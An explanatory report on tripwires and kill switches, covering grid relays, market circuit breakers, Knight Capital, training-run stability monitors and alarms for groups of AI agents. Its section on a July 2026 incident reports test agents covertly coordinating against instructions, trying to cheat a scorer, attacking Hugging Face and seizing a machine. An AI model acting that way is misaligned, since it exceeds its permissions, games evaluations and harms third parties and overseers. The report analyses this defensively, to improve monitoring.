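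The last line of defence also partly defeated itself. At 48.8 Hz, relays disconnected 892 MW of net demand, affecting 1.15 million customers. But demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW, because about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, cancelling about 60% of the relief. Ofgem could not fully explain this loss. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, notes that relays that cut off a local area also disconnect its generators, and questions whether the scheme still suits a grid with so many local generators. Some of the generators cut off in 2019 were under contract to supply backup power.

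What remained was enough to bring the frequency back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second. The frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

Shutting down was not the safe option for some of the equipment involved. At Little Barford, the steam turbine shut down as a precaution because its three speed sensors disagreed. The steam it would have used then raised the pressure elsewhere in the plant, which tripped one gas turbine and led staff to shut down the other, so the grid lost all three turbines.

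Safety systems also shut down on 29 trains around London when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. On 22 of them, the shutdown stayed locked until a technician came to reset it. Passengers had to leave stranded trains, and operators cancelled 371 services in full and 220 in part. Ofgem concluded that these services would not have been disrupted if the trains had restarted automatically once the frequency returned to normal.

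### Changing thousands of relays

The industry had already begun to replace the old settings before the power cut. Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* sets out the new rules. A rate-of-change relay should trip at 1 Hz per second, eight times the old threshold, and only after a half-second delay. Owners had to stop using vector shift relays to detect loss of mains. Generators that did not comply by 31 August 2022 could lose their connection.

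The delay is a persistence rule that filters out brief disturbances. An island where supply nearly matches demand may drift too slowly to reach the higher threshold. Engineers accepted that they would miss more islands in order to avoid spurious trips across the country.

A relay that trips too readily puts the whole grid at risk but does its owner little harm, so the programme paid owners to make the change, and even then it took years. National Grid ESO's *Window One Report* records 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 MW at a cost of about £6 million. After the fourth round, National Grid ESO reported that too few sites had applied that had relays with low settings, which were the most dangerous. According to the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme's *ALoMCP Window Five Report*, a fast-track scheme then brought in 49 such sites for an extra £5,000 each,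 or £245,000 in total.

By March 2026, NESO estimated that only 54 MW of generation still had the 0.125 setting, or 126 MW with allowances for uncertainty and unreported changes. The equivalent figures for vector shift are 371 MW and 1,717 MW, but a single fault affects only one region and would typically disconnect at most about 131 MW.

The grid's resilience was also partly tested on 14 March 2025, when three generating units failed almost together. The grid lost about 1.8 GW, nearly as much as it lost through large stations and relays in 2019. This apparently didn't trigger automatic demand disconnection, since Bell, writing in January 2026, gives 9 August 2019 as the most recent case. The new settings can't be the whole explanation, because the operator had also added batteries that respond very quickly to a falling frequency.

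Ofgem's report shows how hard it is to track protection settings across thousands of sites. Larger generators should have had new frequency limits since 2010 and new rate-of-change settings since 2014, but some had apparently kept the old ones. Manufacturers may also have set limits inside other generators' electronics that neither the owner nor the network company knew about.

Each relay's setting was reasonable for one small generator, whose loss would barely affect the grid. But thousands of generators with the same setting behaved like one large power station that failed whenever the grid was already in trouble. Installing the same tripwire on many computers would create a similar risk if the remaining machines had to take over the work of those that stopped.

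Britain's scheme for disconnecting customers avoids this by acting in stages. The first stage removes about 5% of demand, and further stages follow only if the frequency keeps falling. The relay problem required a change to the threshold. Staging alone would not have solved it, because every generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse. Bell suggests adding a small random delay to each household device that responds to electricity prices, since these devices might otherwise all switch on at once.

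### Market-wide trading halts

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage. The United States introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. They halted trading only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*.

The current American rules compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close, so they use level thresholds. China adopted a similar rule for its CSI 300 index at the start of 2016, with lower thresholds that were closer together.

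| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 5%: 15-minute halt | 7%: 15-minute halt |
| Second threshold | 7%: closed for the day | 13%: 15-minute halt |
| Third threshold | None | 20%: closed for the day |
| Further fall after the first halt that would close the market | 2.1% | 14% |
| Days with a halt | 2 of the rule's 4 trading days | 4 in the month |
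| Days when the market closed early | 2 | 0 |

On 4 January, the first day of trading under the Chinese rule, the index fell 5% soon after lunch, which halted trading for 15 minutes. Within a few minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening, including the halt. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening, saying that its harm outweighed its benefits and that some investors had traded early as the index approached a threshold. Chinese shares continued to lose value that month without the rule, so it was not the only reason for the fall.

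In March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread, the American market halted four times. MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the details:

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". However, its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, which had helped write or operate the rules.

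The wider gap between the American thresholds probably explains part of the difference from China. A shareholder who wanted to sell after the first Chinese halt knew that a further fall of about 2% would close the market until the next day. Waiting was much less risky for an American shareholder in the same position, who faced at most another 15-minute halt unless prices fell by a further 14%.

Halts in connected markets can also interfere with each other. Before three of the four American halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight to their own limit of 5%, below which nobody could trade them. When share trading opened, traders therefore had no freely moving futures price to indicate how far the market might fall. The futures exchange later widened the limit to 7% to match the one for shares. It also let futures trading restart five minutes before share trading after a halt, so that traders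 would have a futures price before shares reopened.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The magnet effect is the claimed tendency of a trading halt to pull prices towards the threshold that triggers it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who fear being unable to sell later will sell sooner, which lowers the price and makes the halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses an equilibrium model to compare the same simulated market with and without a halt rule. According to MIT Sloan, the rule generally lowered prices. One reason is that investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot adjust their holdings while the market is closed, so they reduce them beforehand. In the model, the rule also made the price more likely to reach the threshold once it was close. But these results depend on how the model represents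 traders. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points to 1991 work by Greenwald and Stein that gives traders unequal access to information and is more favourable to halts.

The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The Golub Center observed that the price falls were large and seemed to speed up towards the threshold. It also cites the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days, the market stabilised near 7% down for most of the rest of the day. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, examined the trades and quotes around the halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, which it considers inconsistent with a rush to sell. It also found that after a halt, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information.

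The apparent acceleration is weak evidence, because a market reaches the 7% threshold only on days when prices are falling hard, so the record would show steep falls before every halt even if the rule had no effect on anyone. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so most of the decisions to sell were responses to overnight news. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

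The federation's finding isn't conclusive either, because if buyers as well as sellers hold back before a halt, even a small sale can move the price a long way. The Chinese case fits the magnet effect best, but it covers only two days during a wider sell-off. The effect is plausible where a halt would be long and the threshold is close. The American experience suggests that short halts and widely spaced thresholds keep it small. A designer can therefore weaken the incentive to act early without keeping the threshold secret.

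### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms also need cut-offs for their own software. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because nothing stopped a faulty program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's SMARS program divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and they didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation signal, but a technician forgot to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

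When the market opened, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace of the incident, the position would have passed that limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show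 limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several simple controls that could have stopped the loss. It had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, no limit on the firm's total exposure that could block trading, and no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. SMARS also had no automatic shutdown, although one of Knight's trading groups had one for certain strategies that lost too much money.

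Staff instead tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Stopping SMARS first would have interrupted customers' orders, but the fault was costing an average of $10 million a minute. Under the cost rule, even a slight suspicion of a fault would have justified a stop.

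A simple level threshold connected to Knight's order system would have been enough, because the errors were large from the first second.

### What the financial rules require

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already applied to Knight. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to:

- block orders that are erroneous or would exceed credit and capital limits set in advance
- have controls to ensure that they comply with all regulatory requirements
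- document the controls and regularly review how well they work
- have the chief executive certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule requires automatic limits on the orders a firm can send out, but according to the SEC's summary, it doesn't specifically prescribe a kill switch. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the incident had cost.

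The European Union's rules, which took effect in January 2018, are more explicit. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. It must apply limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages before orders go out, and its real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.

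Another provision addresses the kind of fault that ruined Knight by requiring the system to switch off automatically after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times. The system must then stay off until a designated employee restarts it. Separately, the EU's MiFID II directive requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If Knight had pressed such a switch after 20 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars in unwanted positions and been exposed to price changes until it closed them. Most of the protection comes from stopping early, before large positions build up.

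## How are growth alarms used on AI training runs and groups of AI agents?

Activity can grow out of control in both a training run and a group of agents, but shutting down a training run is less disruptive. A developer can usually resume the run from a saved copy, so a false alarm wastes little. Agents may be working on other people's systems, and if the alarm trips late, they may already have done harm that can't be undone by restoring a saved copy.

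### Loss spikes and divergence

During training, a model makes predictions on one batch of data after another. After each batch, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient. A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss that soon reverses. In a divergence, the loss rises and doesn't come back down.

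In a simple model of training, each adjustment can make the next one larger. Suppose the loss is a valley with curvature c and its bottom at 0, a parameter is at position x, and each step moves it downhill by the learning rate η times the gradient. After one step, the parameter is at (1 − ηc)x. If ηc is below 2, it gets closer to the bottom. If ηc is 2.05, each step overshoots the bottom and lands 5% further away on the other side. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so it grows by about 10% a step and doubles about every seven steps.

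Many training programs limit the size of each adjustment to the model, which prevents some spikes in the loss. If the loss spikes anyway, engineers can wait for it to recover, or return to a saved state and skip some of the data. The team that trained PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, saw about 20 spikes in the largest version. The team restarted from a saved state about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss did not spike again at that point. The same batches caused no spike when the team used them from a different saved state, so the data alone did not cause the spikes. If going back doesn't help, engineers have to stop the run and change its settings.

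### The OLMo stability monitor

OLMo is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its training software includes a monitor, published in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*, that works as follows:

1. Store the last 128 values of the loss and of the gradient norm.
2. At each step, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the stored values.
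3. Count a spike if the new loss or the new gradient norm is more than six standard deviations above its mean.
4. Add the new values to the store and drop the oldest.
5. Record the share of the last 10,000 steps that had a spike, and the share since the start of the run.

The monitor only records a score, so it does not trigger an alarm or a trip unless someone connects the score to one.

Its score measures brief spikes better than divergence. If the loss jumps to a much higher level and stays there, the first high value counts as a spike, but it is also added to the stored values and raises their mean and standard deviation. After four high values, the next one is no longer six standard deviations above the mean. A run that has permanently failed therefore adds at most four spikes to the score, or 0.04% of 10,000 steps, unless the gradient norm keeps spiking.

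### Why a moving window misses smooth growth

Smooth exponential growth is even harder for such a rule to detect, because the growth also widens the spread of the stored values. Suppose a metric has grown by a factor R over the window, without noise. In units where the newest value is 1, the mean of the window is

m = (1 − 1/R) / ln R,

and the mean of the squared values is

q = (1 − 1/R²) / (2 ln R).

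The standard deviation is √(q − m²), so the newest value is three standard deviations above the mean when

1 − m = 3√(q − m²).

If R is large, the terms 1/R and 1/R² are negligible, and the condition becomes a² − 6.5a + 10 = 0, where a = ln R. The solutions are a = 4, which makes R about 55, and a = 2.5, which is too small for the approximation to hold. Solving the full equation gives R = 61, so the metric must grow about sixtyfold within the window.

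At 10% growth an hour, the metric in the running example takes 43 hours to grow sixtyfold and reaches its damage limit after 48. Exponential growth looks the same at every scale, so with a 24-hour window the newest value is always about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, whether the metric is at 1,000 or a million. Waiting therefore doesn't make the growth easier to detect. Linear growth is even harder to detect because its newest value is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

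Stricter thresholds quickly become unreachable. A threshold of four standard deviations requires about 2,500-fold growth within the window. OLMo's rule, which uses six standard deviations and 128 separate values, requires the metric to grow by at least 13% a step, or about six-million-fold over the window.

A constant background makes no difference, because it raises the newest value and the mean equally. In the valley example, the excess loss grows by 10% a step, too slowly for the OLMo rule to detect. If the loss starts at 2.5 with random noise of 0.02, the excess takes about 60 steps to grow from the size of the noise to 9. The loss is then 11.5, the same as for a model that guesses at random among 100,000 possible words. The monitor would probably count no spikes on the way. A real divergence is usually rougher, which makes the rule more likely to detect it.

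A log-slope rule detects the same growth early. If the noise is independent from step to step, the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the last 12 losses is six standard errors above zero by the time the loss reaches 2.7. The loss then takes about 40 more steps to reach 11.5.

The moving window does work when fast growth follows a long steady period. Suppose a metric has stood at 100 for two days, with 20% noise, and then grows by 10% an hour. With a 48-hour window, the newest value reaches three standard deviations above the mean after about six hours, roughly as soon as a log-slope rule could detect the growth. At 2% an hour, the newest value never gets much beyond two standard deviations except by chance, while a log-slope rule can detect the growth after about 23 hourly readings. A monitor can run both rules, since the moving window is better at detecting jumps and the log-slope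 rule is better at detecting steady growth.

### What can grow in a group of agents

Several metrics of a group of agents can grow by feedback, but all of them can also grow for ordinary reasons.

| Metric | How it can feed on itself | Ordinary cause of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Agents started | Agents start further agents | Staff launch a new batch |
| Messages | Messages prompt replies and attract more agents | More agents use an approved channel |
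| Tool calls (uses of other software) | Each result suggests further calls | Tasks become longer |
| Spending | Agents buy computing time and use it to run more agents | Customers send more work |
| Machines reached | Each machine holds passwords for others | Staff add machines |

Of these metrics, the number of machines the agents have reached is the most similar to the spread of an Internet worm. Staff know how many machines they assigned, so they can subtract those from the total and monitor the rest.

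Some failures don't grow exponentially. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which agents fell into a loop that consumed resources for nine days. If a loop spends money at a constant rate, total spending grows linearly and its percentage growth rate falls every day. Spending would become less likely to cross a growth threshold as the bill rose, but a fixed spending limit would stop the loop.

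Agents can also misbehave more often as training proceeds. In a review after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that one model had increasingly probed computer systems outside its task over part of a training run. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped the model complete the task, and the reward made it more common. The review also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all such communication would therefore have shown a stable rate. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training runs, based on how severe the behaviour is.

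A monitor can respond without stopping everything at once. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* lists slowing the service and switching to a backup system as possible automatic responses. It also warns that gradual deterioration can stay below every threshold while the damage adds up.

### A kill switch built from two deviation scores

Marín and Chaudhary propose RiskGate, a system that allows or blocks each action an agent tries to take. It compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its usual mix and reacts if the difference exceeds a threshold. A learning algorithm chooses the threshold and receives a reward for each correct decision and a penalty for each wrong one.

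The system's kill switch monitors the learning algorithm. It calculates

S = 0.6 × z_r + 0.4 × z_s,

where z_r is how many standard deviations the variability of the rewards is above normal, and z_s is the same for how often the algorithm switches thresholds. If S exceeds 3.0, RiskGate stops using the learned thresholds and returns to fixed, conservative ones. The agent keeps running. The paper also uses "kill switch" for a full stop, which is the last resort when the system cannot tighten its thresholds any further.

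Marín and Chaudhary chose the weights themselves, giving z_r more weight because they consider unstable rewards a direct sign of trouble. They call the trigger roughly a three-sigma deviation, which is true only if the two scores always move together. If the scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, S's is √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.72. The trigger is then 4.2 standard deviations above normal, which chance alone produces about once in 63,000 tests instead of once in 740. If only one score is abnormal, z_r has to reach 5 or z_s 7.5 to trigger the switch, so a disturbance of the same size could trigger it through z_r but not through z_s.

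The rewards may also arrive very late, because RiskGate uses later checks, such as fraud investigations, to determine whether a decision was right. According to the paper, these checks are expected to take hours to months. A kill switch that gives most of its weight to these rewards has to wait that long to react to them.

The scoring of errors is questionable too. RiskGate's learning algorithm gets 1.5 points for blocking a real anomaly and 0.5 for allowing a normal action. It loses 1 point for missing an anomaly and 2 for a false alarm. Under this scoring, blocking is worthwhile only if an anomaly is more likely than not. The paper presents this asymmetry as conservative, but it favours letting doubtful actions through. In the earlier example, where a trip cost $50,000 and an instability cost $5 million, intervention was worthwhile at a probability of 1%.

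RiskGate also tries to predict when the system will leave its safe range. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of a health index and calculates when the line will reach zero. For example, an index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second has about 35 seconds left. According to the paper, a straight line overestimates the time left if the decline is accelerating. If a fault has used up half of the safety margin and is growing by 10% an hour, a line with the current slope predicts that the margin will run out in 10.5 hours, but it will actually run out in 7.3 hours.

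The evidence for RiskGate consists of working software, a comparison with published lists of agent failures, and two attack scenarios worked out on paper. The quantitative evaluation is still to come, so the kill switch's false-alarm rate and detection delay are unknown. RiskGate's mathematical guarantee is that the system always has a permitted action available. This guarantee is weak, as stated in the paper, because stopping always counts as a permitted action.

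### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the Internet. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 later attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

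Many agents had a task that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The table combines the two accounts. Times are in UTC.

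| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an earlier message board and reaching the Internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down a shared server, and a new alert leads staff to take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume with a rebuilt server |
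| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
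| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the breach began, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account.

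Stopping the models everywhere took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. A kill switch needs a complete list of what is running, so OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests by type across the company.

### Could a growth alarm have come earlier?

Judging by the published counts, an alarm on the message board could have gone off about two days before the breach. The number of agents posting rose from 1 to 53 in the first three hours. If the growth was exponential, its rate was 1.3 per hour and the number doubled about every half hour. A monitor taking a reading every 15 minutes would probably have detected the growth by 02:00 on 9 July, almost 51 hours before agents obtained data from Hugging Face.

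Growth then slowed. Over the next three hours, the number of agents posting rose only from 53 to 76, a doubling time of almost six hours, and the number of new messages fell to 765, from 1,188 in the first three hours. A growth threshold on messages per hour could have been crossed in the first few hours, but a monitor started at 02:00 would have recorded a falling metric.

METR found that many more agents joined later, when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. An alarm on the number of agents posting would have had to distinguish these launches from recruitment by the agents themselves. The share of running agents that posted would have been a better metric, because a new batch does not raise it by itself.

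A level threshold would have been simpler because the monitor would not have needed to estimate a growth rate. The agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so the normal number of messages was zero, and even a generous limit of 100 would have been passed in the first three hours. Over the five days to the end of 13 July, agents posted about 520 messages an hour on average, only a third more than the hourly rate in the first three hours. This was more like a jump to a new level than sustained exponential growth.

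These calculations assume that someone was counting the messages as they were posted, but METR reconstructed the counts and times afterwards from server records and agents' transcripts. AI agents did much of the analysis, and METR describes them as often unreliable. The board was also in a place that nobody had intended for communication, so whoever set up a monitor would have needed to know where to look.

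The total number of entries on the server might have been a more practical metric. By 19 July, the part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders, of which only 1.2 million belonged to messages. METR estimates from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use, so there were roughly 20 times as many entries as ordinary use would have produced. Counting entries wouldn't have required interpreting the messages, but the reports don't give hourly totals, so we can't calculate when an alarm based on this count would have gone off.

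Earlier detection alone might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, responders found agents using a message board and decided that the run could continue. In July, heavy traffic shut down the server, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Another alarm would have gone to an organisation that had already let a similar case continue, while an automatic trip would have stopped the run without waiting for a human decision.

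### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, AI monitors read the models' written reasoning and check their actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around security. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

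Under the new rule, responders must stop the run unless they have a reason to let it continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This fits the cost rule, since pausing a test usually does little harm compared with an attack on another company. It also limits the delay to about an hour after the monitor finds the problem, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. An hour is still long, because at the first evening's pace the number of agents posting would almost quadruple in that time.

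When OpenAI described the procedure to Congress in a letter of 2 September 2026, the alarm still did not trigger a shutdown by itself. Digital Trends, citing Reuters' reading of the letter, reports that responders decide whether to pause and that automatic shutdown is still only a goal. The technical report describes an intermediate step in which the system would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would help if a responder is asleep, but not if they wrongly dismiss the alert.

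OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have left enough time for the thirty-minute rule to work. But OpenAI was judging its own system, and it already knew what the agents had done. The claim also covers only detection, and a monitor sensitive enough to catch this case might also interrupt many harmless runs.

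The new monitors mostly check agents' reasoning and actions, so they can flag a single agent before any metric has grown. OpenAI is also adding checks on the volume of traffic over approved network connections, which are closer to a stability tripwire. The two methods can support each other, because traffic checks can detect a sudden rise regardless of how the agents explain their behaviour, and the agents' reasoning may show whether the rise has a harmless cause.

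## Could a tripwire recognise runaway AI progress in time?

AI progress as a whole has been roughly exponential for years, so a tripwire on it has to detect a rise in the growth rate, not just growth, early enough for people to respond.

Recognising runaway AI progress is harder than detecting growth, because the monitor needs growth rates from at least two periods, and each rate has its own error. In theory, an observer who logged every small improvement could recognise acceleration with more than half the time left. With today's metrics, observers can notice that progress has sped up, but they can't reliably tell whether AI itself is the cause.

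### The explosion threshold

Models of runaway AI progress often start from an equation that economists use for technology in general. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling labour doubles progress. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and labour stays constant, the growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

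If AI systems do all the research, better software also means more research labour, so E is proportional to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β,

where c is a constant. The growth rate is cA^ε, so everything depends on the sign of ε. At zero, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. Below zero, progress slows down as ideas run out faster than AI can replace them. Above zero, each improvement speeds up the next, and A reaches infinity after a time of 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate.

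Li and colleagues illustrate this with central estimates from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so ε is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Infinitely many doublings would take 19 months in total, at which point A would be infinite. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

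Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI research is on. The sign of ε depends on whether λ/β is above 1, and one estimate of that ratio in the working paper has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues turned the interval into an illustrative probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median time to the explosion is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The mean time is infinite because the time to the explosion grows without limit as the ratio falls towards 1.

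### What a deployment delay changes

In the equation, a better AI system joins the research workforce immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy it first. Li and colleagues therefore make research labour at any moment depend on AI quality a fixed time D earlier.

With any fixed delay, however short, A never becomes infinite. Suppose D is three months. The systems doing research over the next three months are ones that companies have already developed, so their total output is finite, and A is still finite at the end of that period. The same argument applies to every three-month period after that.

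Growth is still extremely fast with the delay. If λ/β is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually multiplies by that ratio in every period of length D. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had grown tenfold by some date, it would have grown a hundredfold 6.4 months later and ten-thousandfold 6.4 months after that. A tripwire would have to act at some finite level of A with or without the delay, so the delay gives it more time but doesn't make it unnecessary.

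Ord calls such growth super-exponential but not singular, and he expects it to be the usual outcome of a feedback loop that speeds itself up. Singular growth would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would fit into two years, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that AI developers could keep shortening the rounds indefinitely, because designing a chip or training a model takes some minimum time.

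He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. The growth rate would rise while AI shortened the research loop, then stay roughly constant at a much higher level, and finally fall as AI approached some ceiling. A monitor that detected only a rising growth rate would stop raising alarms in the middle phase, when progress was fastest, so it would need a second threshold on the growth rate itself.

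Ord also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. This would help a tripwire because generation times are measured in days, so they can be compared from year to year without an agreed scale of intelligence.

### The cube-root detection law

How early could an ideal observer recognise acceleration? Li and colleagues answer this for a simple experiment. Improvements arrive at random times, and each increases A by the same fraction h. If progress is steadily exponential, they arrive at a constant average rate. If it is accelerating, each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ, where

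ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h).

With ε at 0.39, an improvement that doubles A raises the arrival rate by 31%, and one that adds 1% raises it by only 0.39%. The observer records how long each of the first n improvements took to arrive and then decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating. For small ℓ, the number of improvements required is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where z depends on the permitted error rate. If the observer may be wrong 5% of the time in either case, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19.

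Suppose each improvement changes the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ. After k improvements, the logarithm differs from its steady value by kℓ, and the evidence in the next waiting time is proportional to k²ℓ². Summing this over n improvements gives total evidence proportional to ℓ²n³. A reliable decision needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n must be proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). Fitting a line to the logarithms of a growing metric gives the same exponent.

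The table uses their exact calculations for ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The growth in A follows from the size and number of the improvements.

| Each improvement increases A by | Improvements needed | Expected time to the decision | Growth in A by then | Expected time left | Share of the initially expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months | 60% |
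| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 8 days | 1% |

The observer does best when progress consists of many small improvements, because their random delays average out. When there are only a few large ones, the observer can't rule out luck as the cause of a run of short waiting times until the arrival rate has changed enormously. Improvement size therefore matters more than anything else in the table, but it is also the quantity with no direct counterpart in reality.

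Even counting improvements is difficult. Li and colleagues point to the mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later after someone found a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas, and none of these figures measures how many will improve the next AI system.

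### Why a real monitor would do worse

The experiment favours the observer, who knows the normal arrival rate, how large any acceleration would be and when it would begin, and who sees every improvement as it happens.

Li and colleagues expect that an observer who didn't know the normal rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements, although they haven't proved this. For improvements of 1%, the observer would need about 207 instead of 130, and the share of time left would fall from 60% to about 45%. A real monitor would also test repeatedly, without knowing when the acceleration began. The theorem doesn't cover either of these conditions, and both require a stricter threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

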